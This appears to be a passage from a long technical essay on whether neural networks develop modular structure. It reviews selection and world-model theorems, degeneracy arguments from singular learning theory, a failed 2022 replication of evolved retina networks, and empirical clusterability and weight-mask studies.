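Nayebi's term "informational modularity" describes the corollary accurately, and he stresses that different tests select for different internal structure. He goes further in the discussion section, where he lists "modular specialization" among the regularities that should appear across architectures as AI systems become more capable, and calls these regularities "inevitable structural consequences of task competence". The corollary supports this if specialization means that a capable agent's memory holds the particular information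 each group of tasks requires. But the proof does not show that the agent will have specialized components an engineer could examine separately, because the agent with one undivided record is a counterexample.

### World models that need not be components

An earlier theorem about world models has the same limitation. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) asked in *General agents contain world models* whether an agent could achieve a wide range of goals without learning how its environment works. They assumed an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and fixed probabilities for moving between them. They defined a world model as an approximation of those probabilities.

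Their method infers the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose that pressing a lever sometimes opens a gate. The investigator gives the agent a choice between two goals: press the lever n times and have the gate open at most k times, or press it n times and have the gate open more than k times. The agent has to commit to one goal at the start. A competent agent picks the more likely goal, so the investigator can estimate how often the gate opens from the value of k at which the agent's choice flips. If the choice flips near k = 70 for 100 presses, the probability is about 0.7.

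The theorem gives a limit on the error. Let P be the true probability of some transition and P̂ the estimate. Let n be the number of subgoals that the agent can handle in sequence, and δ its maximum failure rate relative to the best possible agent. Then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For a transition with probability P = 0.5, the choices of an optimal agent that can handle 51 subgoals give an estimate of P that is within 0.1 of the true value. If the agent's failure rate is one half, the maximum error rises only to about 0.14. An agent that can handle long sequences of goals must therefore have an accurate model, even if it is fairly unreliable. By contrast, Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes may reveal nothing about the probabilities, even if the agent is optimal.

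They also tried a simplified version of the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The average error still fell as the agents learned to handle longer sequences, at about the rate the theorem predicts.

The investigator needs only the agent's policy, the rule that maps each history and goal to an action. The policy could be an enormous lookup table with one entry for every combination of history and goal. The table would contain a world model in the theorem's sense, because the investigator could work out the transition probabilities from its entries. Yet no region of the table would be the world model, and nothing would use the model to plan. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they proved only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it for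 any particular purpose.

Santiago Cifuentes later extended this line of work in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026). Such results apply to more agents when they assume less about what the agent sees, but they don't show where in the agent the world model is.

### Solutions with more room

A theorem about an agent's parts has to start from a description of the agent that includes parts. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics founded by Sumio Watanabe, starts from such a description, the model's parameters. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) uses the theory to argue that neural networks are biased towards modular solutions.

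The argument depends on degeneracy, the freedom to change parameters without changing what the network computes. For example, if two inputs to a unit are always equal, only the sum of their weights matters, so one weight can rise and the other fall by the same amount without changing the output.

This freedom gives a solution more room in the space of possible parameter settings. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's. As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes as a measure of the network's effective complexity. In the simplest case, some of the N parameters have no effect on the loss and each of the others raises it quadratically. If N_free parameters have no effect,

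λ = (N − N_free) / 2

so 2λ is the number of parameters that matter.

For example, two solutions might have equal loss and ten parameters each, with four parameters that matter in the first and six in the second. Their coefficients are then 2 and 3. Ignoring constant factors, the first has 100 times as much room as the second at ε = 0.01, and 10,000 times as much at ε = 0.0001.

A Bayesian learner spreads its belief over all parameter settings and shifts it towards those that fit the data. Between two solutions that fit equally well, most of its belief ends up on the one surrounded by a larger volume of settings that fit almost as well. *Patterning* (2026) describes this as a preference for simpler solutions, with simplicity measured by λ. Gradient descent, however, follows a single path through the parameter space and never compares volumes. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning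 from Physical Data* (2026) treats the neighbourhood of a trained network as if it were a Bayesian model, and cites experiments in which this approach was informative. These experiments are evidence that the theory helps to describe trained networks, but they don't prove that gradient descent chooses between solutions as a Bayesian learner would.

### Why modules might add freedom

Two free directions in parameter space can interfere with each other. If the loss is w₁²w₂² and both weights are zero, either weight can change alone without raising the loss, but changing both raises it. The settings with zero loss form a cross, which has one dimension. If the loss depends on neither weight, both can change at once, and the settings with the same loss fill a two-dimensional plane.

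In a network of two modules with no connections between them, a free direction in one module can't interfere with a free direction in the other, so the network has at least as much freedom as the two modules combined. If the first module passes a variable to the second, a change inside the first is certain not to disturb the second only if it also leaves that variable unchanged. Each further variable adds another constraint, so fewer directions are certain to remain free. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that, all else being equal, networks with fewer and weaker connections between modules should have more freedom, and therefore a lower λ.

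They turned this reasoning into a measure for finding modules. An investigator chooses a loss cutoff, ε, below which differences count as noise. A connection weaker than √ε counts as zero, and a stronger one, of strength w, gets a score proportional to log(w/√ε). The investigator then looks for the division of the network that minimises the total score of the connections between modules.

With ε = 0.0001, √ε is 0.01. Two connections of strength 0.1 add a penalty of log₁₀(10) = 1 each, for a total of 2. A single connection of strength 1 also adds a penalty of 2. Two weak connections through different variables are therefore as bad for modularity as one connection ten times as strong as either. The basic Q score can't make this comparison because it only counts links. Unlike Q, the new measure gives a perfect score to a single module that contains the whole network, so a search also needs some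 rule about the number or size of the modules.

Several steps in the argument remain unproved. Bushnaq and colleagues calculated the freedom within modules while holding the connections between them fixed, and did not work out what happens when the connections also vary. They assumed that the constraints from different connections are independent and that equally strong connections would remove about as much freedom as each other. They acknowledged that low-loss modular solutions might not exist for real tasks, or that non-modular solutions might be far more numerous. They knew of no compelling reason for non-modular networks to have an advantage in degeneracy, but they offered the argument as a heuristic, not a theorem.

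The copying network shows why the connections between modules matter. Suppose its hidden units pass on their weighted sums unchanged. The network has eight possible weights, and any mixing of the two inputs that the output weights can undo gives a perfect solution. Four parameters matter in every solution, whether threaded or tangled, so λ is the same for all of them. Almost all the solutions are tangled, because keeping the threads separate requires particular weights to be exactly zero.

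To deal with this kind of freedom, Bushnaq and colleagues redescribe the network in a way that removes it, and only then look for modules. Their proposed redescription, the interaction basis, would separate the two threads of a simple linear network whenever the strengths of their effects on the output differ enough. They report that, in a follow-up study, a variant produced sparse, modular and interpretable descriptions of toy models but was much less useful on large language models. This result is a setback for the method, but it does little to test whether modular networks have lower learning coefficients.

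Unlike the original prediction, this argument doesn't require goals to change during training. It requires only that the task has a good modular solution and that training favors solutions with more room. If the argument holds, modules could appear in a network trained on one fixed objective, and the usual worry that they would disappear when the goals stopped changing would no longer apply.

Later work on the learning coefficient has mostly addressed related questions. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) applies refined versions of the coefficient to attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a language model's input. This can show when heads take on different roles, but the designers had already divided the network into heads, so it doesn't settle whether training would divide an undivided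 network.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimates the volume around a network directly, partly so that researchers can compare networks from unrelated regions of parameter space. The coefficient alone isn't enough for this comparison because it gives only the rate at which the volume shrinks. If one solution has a volume of ε² and another 1,000 × ε³, the first has the lower coefficient, but at ε = 0.01 the second has ten times the volume. A direct test of the modularity argument would compare volumes for modular and tangled networks that perform equally well.

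### What a structural theorem would have to assume

A structural theorem has to specify an architecture, so that "part" has a definite meaning. It also needs some pressure that makes non-modular arrangements worse than modular ones.

Only some penalties provide that pressure. Weight decay, which is common in AI training, penalizes the sum of the squared weights. In the copying network, separate threads use four weights of 1, so the sum is 4. The tangled version can be rescaled so that its hidden units hold (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2. It then uses eight weights of size 1/√2, whose squares also sum to 4, so weight decay favours neither version. A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights favours the threads, because that sum is 4 for the threads and about 5.7 for the tangled version. This penalty is a kind of connection cost, the biologists' rival explanation for modularity, which could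 therefore be one of the theorem's assumptions.

*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) proves a result about networks whose units can't have negative activity and are penalised for the energy they use. In these networks, the best representation gives each variable its own units if every combination of the variables' extreme values can occur. Heat and humidity, for instance, may be strongly correlated, but they would get separate units as long as hot-dry, hot-humid, cold-dry and cold-humid days all sometimes happen. The theorem therefore links the structure of the world to the structure of a representation without requiring the variables to be independent. However, it describes the optimal representation, which an optimiser may not reach.

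The argument therefore also needs assumptions about the optimiser. *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (2024) derives the exact course of gradient descent in deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear functions between them. It studies a family of datasets containing a simpler substructure that a network could exploit to generalise better. An undivided network could have implemented a mapping that used only this substructure, but gradient descent did not find that mapping for any dataset in the family. Networks with built-in modules could learn it only if their modules separated the substructure perfectly from everything else.

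In linear networks, gradient descent can fail to exploit useful structure in the data, and a division that the designers choose has to match the data exactly. A theorem supporting the prediction would have to cover the nonlinear networks that developers train. It would have to show that an undivided network, trained by ordinary gradient descent on data whose parts vary separately, reaches a modular solution and stays there.

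## The 2022 attempt to test the prediction on small networks

Without a structural theorem, one can still test the prediction by varying the goals of some networks and seeing whether modules appear. Callum McDougall, Lucius Bushnaq and a colleague who posts as Avery tried this in 2022. They worked part-time for about ten weeks at AI Safety Camp, a programme for people who want to try AI safety research, with Wentworth as their mentor. They hoped eventually to prove a few selection theorems about when any optimised system becomes modular. They started by checking the best-known evidence, the retina experiment of Kashtan and Alon.

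### A replication without modules

The team copied the 2005 study's eight-pixel retina, its tiny networks (fewer than twenty units), its use of evolution instead of gradient descent, and its comparison between a fixed goal and an alternating one. They changed other parts of the set-up. For example, they used a simpler rule for choosing which networks became parents of the next generation. They left out the other half of the study, the evolved logic circuits, because the neural networks were easier to program.

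In the original experiment, varying the goal had produced a module for each side of the retina. The team's networks were non-modular whether or not the goal varied, and changing the mutation rate, population size or selection rule made no difference. In April 2022 the team reported that the replication had "mostly failed" and that they were working on a more exact one.

They argued that an effect as general as Kashtan and Alon suggested shouldn't depend on small details of the set-up. That is a fair criticism of the claim that varied goals reliably produce modules, but an inexact copy can't show that the original result was wrong. Clune and colleagues had already found the effect on the same task with a multi-objective evolutionary algorithm, so it doesn't seem to depend on one particular procedure.

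The effect does seem to need the right switching rate, since Clune and colleagues found much less modularity when the goal changed slowly. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, add that the effect can fail to appear with other types of network. The 2022 team did not say whether they varied the switching rate, so they may just have switched too fast or too slowly.

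### Tuned to the switch, or lost in the search

The team left open whether selection had favoured non-modular networks tuned to the one recurring switch or the algorithm couldn't find modular solutions.

Kashtan and Alon proposed that many goal changes guide a population towards a region where good solutions to each goal lie close together, and that this region seemed to correspond to modular networks. The tuning explanation disputes only the second claim. A tangled network that solves one goal and happens to be one mutation away from solving the other is also in such a region. Selection favours networks that are close to both solutions, and modularity is only one way of achieving this.

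*Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015), a simulation study, gives this idea some support. The target pattern of gene activity alternated over time, and no combination of parameters increased modularity. The researchers suspected that this was because the whole pattern changed at each switch, so they tried a version in which only half the genes mattered for the contest between host and parasite, but modularity did not evolve there either. They concluded that networks can produce new patterns by being sensitive to mutation, without being modular. However, their targets were not built from shared subtasks as the retina goals are, so the study is an analogy rather than a second failed replication.

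Clune and colleagues' results count against the tuning explanation. Their repeated switching should have given tangled networks every opportunity to specialize, yet modularity still rose. Some tuning may have happened in their experiments too, since Q can rise without a clean split between the left and right halves of the retina, but tuning can't fully explain the results.

One way to distinguish between the team's two explanations would be to start with hand-built modular networks and then alternate the goals. If non-modular networks that switched between goals faster replaced them, tuning would be the better explanation. If the modular networks survived, the original problem was probably that evolution couldn't produce them.

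### Ten experiments

The team soon had more theories than they could test, with only one person writing code. In June 2022 they published a list of ten experiments and invited readers to run them.

Two of the ten followed directly from the failed replication. The first was to test randomly sampled goals on a modern network trained by gradient descent, using pairs of handwritten digits. The second was to repeat the logic-circuit experiment, which nobody on the team had attempted. The supplementary material for the 2005 paper had apparently gone offline by May 2022, but Kashtan still had the code and was happy to share it.

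Two other proposals concerned the breadth of solutions. The team suspected that small changes to the weights do less harm in modular networks. To test this, an experimenter would train several networks of varying modularity to zero loss, nudge their weights and measure how quickly the loss grew. The team had already tried this on simple networks with the retina task and wrote that the idea "seems to hold up", but they gave no figures. Their trial was an early, small version of the comparison still needed to test the degeneracy argument. The second proposal was to build tools to visualise the shape of broad solutions in real networks.

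The team proposed testing connection costs under gradient descent. The units of an artificial network have no location, so the experimenter would give each one a position on a line or a plane and penalise links by their length, then compare the result with a flat penalty on all links. The failed replication had not made the team doubt connection costs as a rival explanation. Bushnaq wrote in a comment that he considered it "basically confirmed" that they play a significant part in modularity, because a network with a limited number of links has to keep the most necessary ones. He didn't think they were the only cause.

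The two subtasks in the retina task run in parallel, but many real tasks are sequential. The team therefore suggested a task in which the pattern on the left determines what the network should look for on the right. An experimenter could then vary either step and see whether it matters which one changes.

The proposal about network size was potentially the most important for AI. Perhaps a small network can work with every parameter interacting with every other, but a large one has too many interactions for the optimiser to coordinate, so training succeeds only by setting many of them to zero. A network with 129 parameters, the number in Clune and colleagues' retina networks, has 8,256 pairs of parameters, while a network with a billion has about 5 × 10¹⁷. If the proposal is right, modularity should increase with size even when the goal never changes. A reader had proposed a simpler version,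 in which several small parts are easier to train than one large network. Bushnaq replied that the optimiser uses only the overall loss, so if one module is working perfectly and another is doing badly, it will change both.

Two experiments concerned noise. Many networks have enough parameters to fit their training data perfectly, including its errors, but an animal can't fit everything it senses and has to discard most of it. Adding fresh random noise to each image and label would put an artificial network in the same position, and might make it sparser and more modular. The other experiment looked at networks with random weights, before any training. Training has to create channels between parts if signals in such a network die out after a short distance, or boundaries if they spread everywhere.

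The team's last experiment was to apply several measures of modularity to the same small network. In the first comparisons, a measure based on the size of the weights and one based on derivatives (how much one unit's activity responds to a small change in another's) could give opposite results, with one showing significant modularity and the other none. This disagreement makes all the other experiments harder to interpret, including the replication, which relied on the Q score.

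### The test on pairs of digits

A reader took up the first item on the list and trained a network on images of two handwritten digits side by side. The network had two units in the layer before the output. In the fixed condition, it had to output x + y, where x and y were the digits. In the varying condition, it had to output ax + by, where a and b were random whole numbers from −8 to 8, excluding zero. The network never received a and b as inputs, so it could discover them only through the loss.

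Training lasted for 100 epochs, or passes through the data. In the varying condition, a and b changed every 10 epochs and were both set to 1 for the last 10, so both kinds of network finished on the same task. Each network trained on only nine random pairs of a and b out of 256 possible ones, so repeats were unlikely. This is much closer to RMVG than anything possible with the retina task.

The reader reasoned that if a network handles the two digits in separate parts, changing one digit should leave many activations as they were. The measure of this was

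change = |v − w| / √(|v| × |w|)

where v and w are the lists of activations before and after one digit is replaced, and the bars denote length. The score averaged 0.68 for the fixed goal, give or take about 0.02, over four runs. For the varying goal it was 0.55, give or take about 0.05, again over about four runs. Once or twice, a network in the varying condition failed to predict anything at all. The reader concluded that varying the goals does something, since the score dropped by about a fifth, but was dissatisfied with the measure and said that the lack of a good one had been the main obstacle.

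The copying networks from earlier show how serious this problem is. Suppose x₁ changes from 1 to 3 while x₂ stays at 2. The hidden activations go from (1, 2) to (3, 2) in the network with separate threads, and from (3, −1) to (5, 1) in the tangled network. Both networks score 0.70, because mixing the units into a sum and a difference changes all the lengths in the same proportion. But adding a third unit to the threaded network, with an activation that is always 2, lowers its score to 0.57. This drop is about as large as the one the reader found, though the added unit does nothing to separate the digits.

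The task also gives the network little reason to prefer separate digits in its two-unit layer. A network that holds x in one unit and y in the other has to change two output weights when a and b change. A network that holds x + y and x − y also has to change two, because

ax + by = [(a + b)/2] × (x + y) + [(a − b)/2] × (x − y)

The varying goal forces the network to keep both digits recoverable, whereas a network trained on the fixed sum could discard everything but the sum. This is informational modularity in Nayebi's sense, and a network can have it even if it doesn't process the digits in separate parts. A better test would use changes that are easy to adapt to when the parts are separate but hard when they are mixed, such as varying a alone.

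### Ducks, shadows and interventions

The team had become convinced that the Q score measures the wrong thing. Calculating it requires turning the network into a graph, and none of the several ways to do this is clearly better justified than the others. A graph made from weights also includes connections that carry no signal, such as large outgoing weights from a unit that never becomes active. Some of these methods ignore a unit's bias, the constant added to its inputs, which can affect whether the unit becomes active.

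The team wanted to measure how much information passes between parts of a network. The standard tool is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable provides about another. But it would give the wrong answer for a network that counts the ducks and the shadows in a picture. Ducks cast shadows, so the two counts would be related even if the network computed them on separate tracks. Mutual information between the tracks would be high although no information passed between them.

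Subtracting the information that both tracks get from the picture doesn't work either. The input determines everything inside the network, so the subtraction always leaves zero, even when one part relies on another's calculation. The team compared this to Christine working out the prime factors of a large number and telling Bob the answer. In principle Bob already had all the information, but he still learns something unless he had done the factorisation himself.

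They proposed to intervene instead. The researcher runs the network on the training data and records how often part B takes each of its values. Then the researcher runs it again, sets B to values drawn at random with those same frequencies, regardless of the input, and observes part C. The information sent from B to C is

Σ P(b) × P(c | do(B = b)) × log₂ [ P(c | do(B = b)) / P(c) ]

summed over all values b and c, where "do" means that the researcher set B to that value. If B has no influence on C, the fraction is always 1, its logarithm is zero and so is the total.

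Suppose, to simplify, that B and C each give a yes or a no, equally often. The two measures then compare as follows.

| How B and C are related | Mutual information | Intervention measure |
|---|---|---|
| Separate duck and shadow tracks that agree on 90% of pictures | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |
| C copies B | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| C reports whether B differs from an independent part of the input | 0 bits | 0 bits |

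The first row shows the improvement the team wanted. The measure fails in the last row, where it is zero even though changing B always changes C. The formula averages over inputs before comparing, so the changes from yes to no cancel those from no to yes. Calculating the exchange separately for each input and then averaging would give the correct answer of 1 bit. The team said they had tested their formula only in a simple thought experiment with coin tosses, and they were unsure which values to force on B.

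To turn this into a modularity score, they suggested measuring the exchange across every possible split of the network into two parts, then dividing the average by the smallest. A network of 23 units has more than four million such splits, so for larger networks a researcher would have to sample them or search for the best one with a measure that takes less compute. After comments from the alignment researcher Quintin Pope, the team also began to doubt that modules should be groups of units, and considered defining them as combinations of units, which is the change needed to handle the tangled copying network.

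### What became of the project

The team continued the work after the camp with funding from the Centre for Effective Altruism. Its series of five posts, named *Selection Theorems* like Wentworth's agenda, ends with a post about what makes some solutions broader than others. None of the five titles mentions a retrospective, a completed exact replication or results for the logic circuits. Later posts link to Wentworth's *Evolution of Modularity*, the most recent in June 2026. None of their titles mentions a new replication, although one could easily have appeared elsewhere.

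Interest in broad solutions outlasted interest in varying goals. Bushnaq moved to Apollo, an AI safety organisation, to work on interpretability, and was first author on the 2024 paper that made the degeneracy argument. Other researchers took up the idea of penalising long connections, and in 2023 they trained networks by gradient descent with such a penalty.

### From twenty units to a large model

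The failed replication weakens the support for the prediction, since the retina networks were its best-known demonstration. But it is only weak evidence about whether the prediction holds for large models. If the team's guess about size is right, modules are least likely to appear in networks of fewer than twenty units, because a network that small can manage all its interactions at once. The search method also matters, since gradient descent might find modular retina networks that random mutation misses, or the reverse.

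A reader pointed out a more basic difference, using the example of a microbe that lives for a week, so that some generations live in winter and others in summer. Its genome doesn't have to change with the seasons, because it can encode a sensor that detects the season and triggers the right behaviour. The retina networks had no such sensor to tell them whether the current goal was "and" or "or", so each switch required new weights. A language model's input usually shows what kind of text or request it is, and the model uses the same weights for every kind. Bushnaq replied that the microbe's case is almost the same as that of Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's gene networks, which did become modular.

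Ellefsen and colleagues had tested a world of this kind in 2015. Their simulated animals lived through three years of alternating summers and winters and had to learn which foods were poisonous in each season. Summer and winter foods activated different inputs, so the inputs always indicated the season. After 20,000 generations, networks selected for performance alone were significantly less modular than networks that also faced a connection cost, and they were worse at retaining what they had learned. Keeping the seasons separate had a clear advantage, but selection for performance alone left much of it unused.

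## Measurements of modularity in ordinarily trained networks

The experiments so far used tiny networks or goals designed to encourage modules. Another way to test the prediction is to look for modules in networks trained on ordinary tasks by gradient descent. Researchers who did this from 2020 onwards, mostly with image classifiers, often found weak clustering in the wiring. They found much less evidence that the clusters match the parts an engineer would divide the task into, and the results often depended on how they measured modularity.

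### Cutting networks where they are weakest

Filan, Hod and colleagues (2020), in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, turned trained networks into graphs, with a node for each unit and a link for each weight. The strength of a link was the absolute size of its weight. An algorithm then looked for the division into groups with the lowest normalised cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ) / vol(Xᵢ)

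Here W(Xᵢ) is the total strength of the links that leave group Xᵢ, and vol(Xᵢ) is the total strength of the link-ends attached to its units. Modular networks have a low n-cut and a high Q. In the earlier example of two triangles joined by one link, each triangle has seven link-ends, one of which belongs to the joining link. The n-cut is therefore 1/7 + 1/7, or about 0.29. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's connections that lead outside it, here 14 per cent.

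A network with a few strong weights and many weak ones may have a low n-cut regardless of where the strong ones are. To control for this, the team made 320 copies of each network and randomly shuffled the weights within each layer of each copy. A network counted as more clusterable than chance only if its n-cut was lower than those of all 320 copies.

The networks had four hidden layers of 256 units and learned to classify handwritten digits, pictures of clothing or small greyscale photographs. The team then pruned small weights until 10 per cent of the weights were left. Without dropout, a training method that switches off random units at each step, 7 of 10 digit networks, all 10 clothing networks and 1 of 10 photograph networks were more clusterable than all their shuffled copies. Five of the photograph networks were less clusterable than all their shuffled copies. With dropout, the number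 of networks more clusterable than all their copies was 10 for digits, 10 for clothing and 9 for photographs. One might expect dropout to reduce clusterability, since it encourages each unit to rely on many others in case some are missing.

A network can be more modular than its shuffled copies without being very modular. The most clusterable set, the clothing networks trained with dropout, had an average n-cut of 1.73 for four groups. About 43 per cent of a typical group's connection strength therefore led outside the group, compared with 50 per cent in the shuffled copies and about 60 per cent in networks before training. Filan and colleagues described their trained networks as "still rather monolithic" in absolute terms.

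*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021), a larger study by the same group, divided each network's neurons into 12 groups and usually compared the network with 50 shuffled copies. All 20 networks that had the original architecture and were trained on the digits or clothing pictures without a penalty on their weights scored as more modular than every one of their shuffled copies, both before and after pruning. But when the researchers divided the neurons of each of another 40 pruned networks into two groups instead, none of the networks passed a similar test.

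The results were also less consistent for convolutional networks, which process images by applying the same small filters at every position. After pruning, none of the 40 small convolutional networks had a lower n-cut than all its shuffled copies. Among larger ones trained on colour photographs, 9 of 10 did with both dropout and pruning, but none did without dropout. Six well-known networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies, but their n-cuts were only about 1 to 7 per cent below the average for the copies.

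The team pruned its networks partly because biologists had proposed that pressure to limit connections causes modularity. A more direct form of that pressure is a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which favours separate threads in the toy copying network. None of the 25 image classifiers trained with this penalty had a lower n-cut than all its shuffled copies, either before or after pruning. In the pruned digit networks, the average n-cut was 10.1, against 2.7 for the copies. The copies' n-cut is probably misleadingly low, because scattering a few strong weights at random leaves small groups of neurons almost cut off from the rest. The test may therefore understate these networks' modularity, but the results don't support the idea that such a penalty is enough to produce it.

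Daniel Filan's group reran its experiments with a different measure of modularity and found no more than one would expect by chance, according to a footnote in a 2022 list of experiments by the team that had failed to replicate the retina result. This is a reason for caution about the whole line of work, but the footnote only relays what Filan told the team. It gives no figures and doesn't name the measure, so the finding is hard to weigh against the published results.

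We should expect the measure to matter, because the same computation can produce different graphs. Suppose a unit receives a weight of 1 from its own group and sends a weight of 1 to another group. Many units output zero for negative sums and pass positive ones on unchanged. If this unit does so, multiplying its incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten doesn't change what the network computes, but the link between the groups now looks a tenth as strong.

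### Does a task with separable parts produce more clusters?

Most of these networks learned a single standard task, so they provide little evidence about whether a modular environment caused their clustering. Filan and colleagues also varied the structure of the task, though they never changed the goal during training. The table gives their results for pruned networks with the original architecture. Where they report runs both with and without dropout, the table uses the runs without dropout.

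| What the network learned | Average n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffled copies | Networks that beat all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Two digits side by side, always the same | 8.92 | 9.04 | 3 of 5 |
| Two unrelated digits, to be added | 8.46 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Two clothing pictures, always of the same type | 8.45 | 8.80 | 4 of 5 |
| Two unrelated clothing pictures, with their label numbers to be added | 8.64 | 9.05 | 5 of 5 |
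| 512 polynomials built from shared terms | 8.01 | 9.30 | 5 of 5 |
| 3,000 images of random noise with random labels | 8.75 | 9.15 | 10 of 10 |
| 60,000 images of random noise with random labels | 9.34 | 9.33 | 0 of 10 |

The pairs of digits are the best evidence for the prediction. When the two digits were unrelated and the network had to add them (keeping only the last digit of the sum), it could process each digit separately and combine the results at the end. Its n-cut was 8 per cent below that of its shuffled copies, compared with 1 per cent when the two digits always matched. But matching pairs are also an easier task, since a network can classify them by looking at only one digit. With pictures of clothing, the n-cut was 4.5 per cent below that of the shuffled copies for unrelated pairs and 4.0 per cent below for matching pairs, which is almost no difference.

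A version for convolutional networks put the two pictures in separate colour channels. Before pruning, 4 of 10 networks with unrelated pictures were more modular than their shuffled copies, and none of 10 with matching pictures were. After pruning, no network in either group was.

The polynomial task produced the largest gap, at 14 per cent. The network received two numbers, x and y, and had to output the sum of every subset of nine terms such as x² and xy², which gives 2⁹ = 512 outputs. A network could compute each term once and reuse it in half of the outputs, much as goals in the biologists' experiments share subtasks. The result fits the prediction, but the team did not compare this task with one that had as many outputs but no shared terms.

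The results on noise are harder to attribute to a modular environment. Random images with random labels have no separable subtasks, yet networks that memorised 3,000 of them had a slightly larger gap than networks trained on ordinary digits. Networks given 60,000 such images couldn't memorise them and showed no clustering beyond chance. Learning something seems to be enough to produce weak clusters, even when the task has no separable parts.

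The researchers had also expected different regions of a network to specialise in different kinds of input. They tested this by mixing digits with pictures of vertical lines, which the network had to count. If specialisation produced modules, networks trained on the mixture should have had a lower n-cut than networks trained on either task alone. Instead, their n-cut was 7.96 or 8.26, depending on whether the two kinds of picture shared labels, compared with 8.88 for digits alone and 7.36 for lines alone. The line pictures are artificial, but training on a mixture of inputs is closer to a language model's situation than training on alternating goals.

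### Do the clusters have separate jobs?

Clusters of weights would be more useful to an engineer if each did something distinct. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether they do by disabling one cluster at a time. They found the clusters from either the weights or the correlations between units' activity. They then divided each cluster by layer and compared the effect of disabling each piece with the effect of disabling 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. They applied four versions of the method to each of five image classifiers.

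A cluster counted as important if disabling it reduced accuracy more than disabling random groups did. Unusually important clusters were more common than expected by chance in all 20 combinations, but the average cluster was more important than random groups in only 7. Both results can hold because a network may have a few very important clusters and many that hardly matter.

The next test was whether each cluster specialized in particular labels, such as "cat" or "ship". If it did, disabling it should have hurt performance on some labels much more than on others. In all 20 combinations, disabling a cluster spread the damage more evenly across labels, on average, than disabling a random group of units did, so the clusters were no better than random groups for finding label-specific modules.

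The clusters did better when tested on input features. The researchers used gradient descent to design an image that excited a whole cluster as strongly as possible, assuming that one image can do this only if the units respond to related things. Clusters usually scored higher than random groups. The largest effects came from clusters built from correlated units, which are likely to respond to the same image anyway. Clusters built from weights alone avoid this circularity, and their advantage over random groups was at most about 20 per cent, in ImageNet networks.

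Hod and colleagues recommended using their method to find groups of units that might be worth studying more closely. The method doesn't identify what a cluster does, and they couldn't be sure that a person would be able to understand it. Their networks all learned fixed image-classification tasks, so the study measured what ordinary training produces but didn't test what causes it.

### Two adders where one would do

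A different approach is to choose a subtask first and then look for the weights that perform it. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) froze the weights of a trained network and trained a mask that kept or deleted each one. The mask had to preserve performance on the chosen subtask, with a penalty for every weight it kept. The surviving weights were the module for that subtask. They argued that looking only at units could be misleading, because two functions can pass through the same unit and still use different weights.

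They looked at whether networks, like well-designed programs, use different parts for different functions and reuse the same part whenever they need the same function again.

Their networks partly met the first requirement. In one task, a network had to add or multiply two numbers and give the last two digits of the result, with an extra input specifying the operation. The masks for addition and multiplication overlapped most near the input and output. When the researchers kept only the addition weights of a feedforward network, whose signals pass straight from input to output, it tended to add even when the input specified multiplication. In the same test, an LSTM, which processes its input over a series of steps, tended to give invalid answers, so its two operations seem to have been less separate.

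The networks failed the second requirement. Csordás and colleagues trained them to compute a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. A programmer would write one adder and use it twice. The feedforward network received only one pair at a time, so it could have done the same. The table shows the results when the researchers kept only the weights for the first sum, and when they deleted only those weights.

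| Weights left in the network | Feedforward: a + b | Feedforward: c + d | LSTM: a + b | LSTM: c + d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those needed for a + b | 100% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| All except those needed for a + b | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |

With 100 possible answers, guessing would be right 1 per cent of the time. The networks had learned two nearly independent adders. Giving the LSTM one pair at a time, to remove any reason to do both sums at once, made little difference.

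This result shows why a high modularity score can mislead. Two separate adders would score well on Q or n-cut, and disabling one would leave the other intact. But someone who corrected an error in the first adder would still have to discover the second. Which weights the network shared depended more on the location of the inputs and outputs than on the similarity of the operations.

Csordás and colleagues suggested that reuse is hard to learn because a standard network has no separate mechanism for moving data. To use one adder for both sums, the network must deliver both pairs of numbers to the same place in the same format. The weights that carry the data also transform it, so gradient descent may produce a second adder more easily than a shared one.

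They found a similar lack of reuse in SCAN, a set of commands such as "jump twice" that a network has to translate into sequences of moves. SCAN is a more demanding test of the prediction because, like randomly sampled modularly varying goals, it repeatedly presents familiar subtasks in new combinations. Unlike in that setup, though, the input states the goal. They first trained networks on the full range of commands, then trained a mask on a subset of the commands in which "jump" appeared only by itself, while other verbs appeared in combinations. If the network had a general rule for "twice", the weights that applied it to other verbs should also have worked for "jump".

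Instead, accuracy dropped sharply on the combinations missing from the selection. In the LSTM, the mask had deleted almost half of the output weights for "jump". The network evidently relied on weights that were specific to particular combinations, even though it had seen all the combinations in training. Accuracy also dropped a lot in a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. These results show that data made of recombined parts isn't sufficient to make a network reuse its own parts, although the models were small ones from 2020 and a large model might not fail in the same way.

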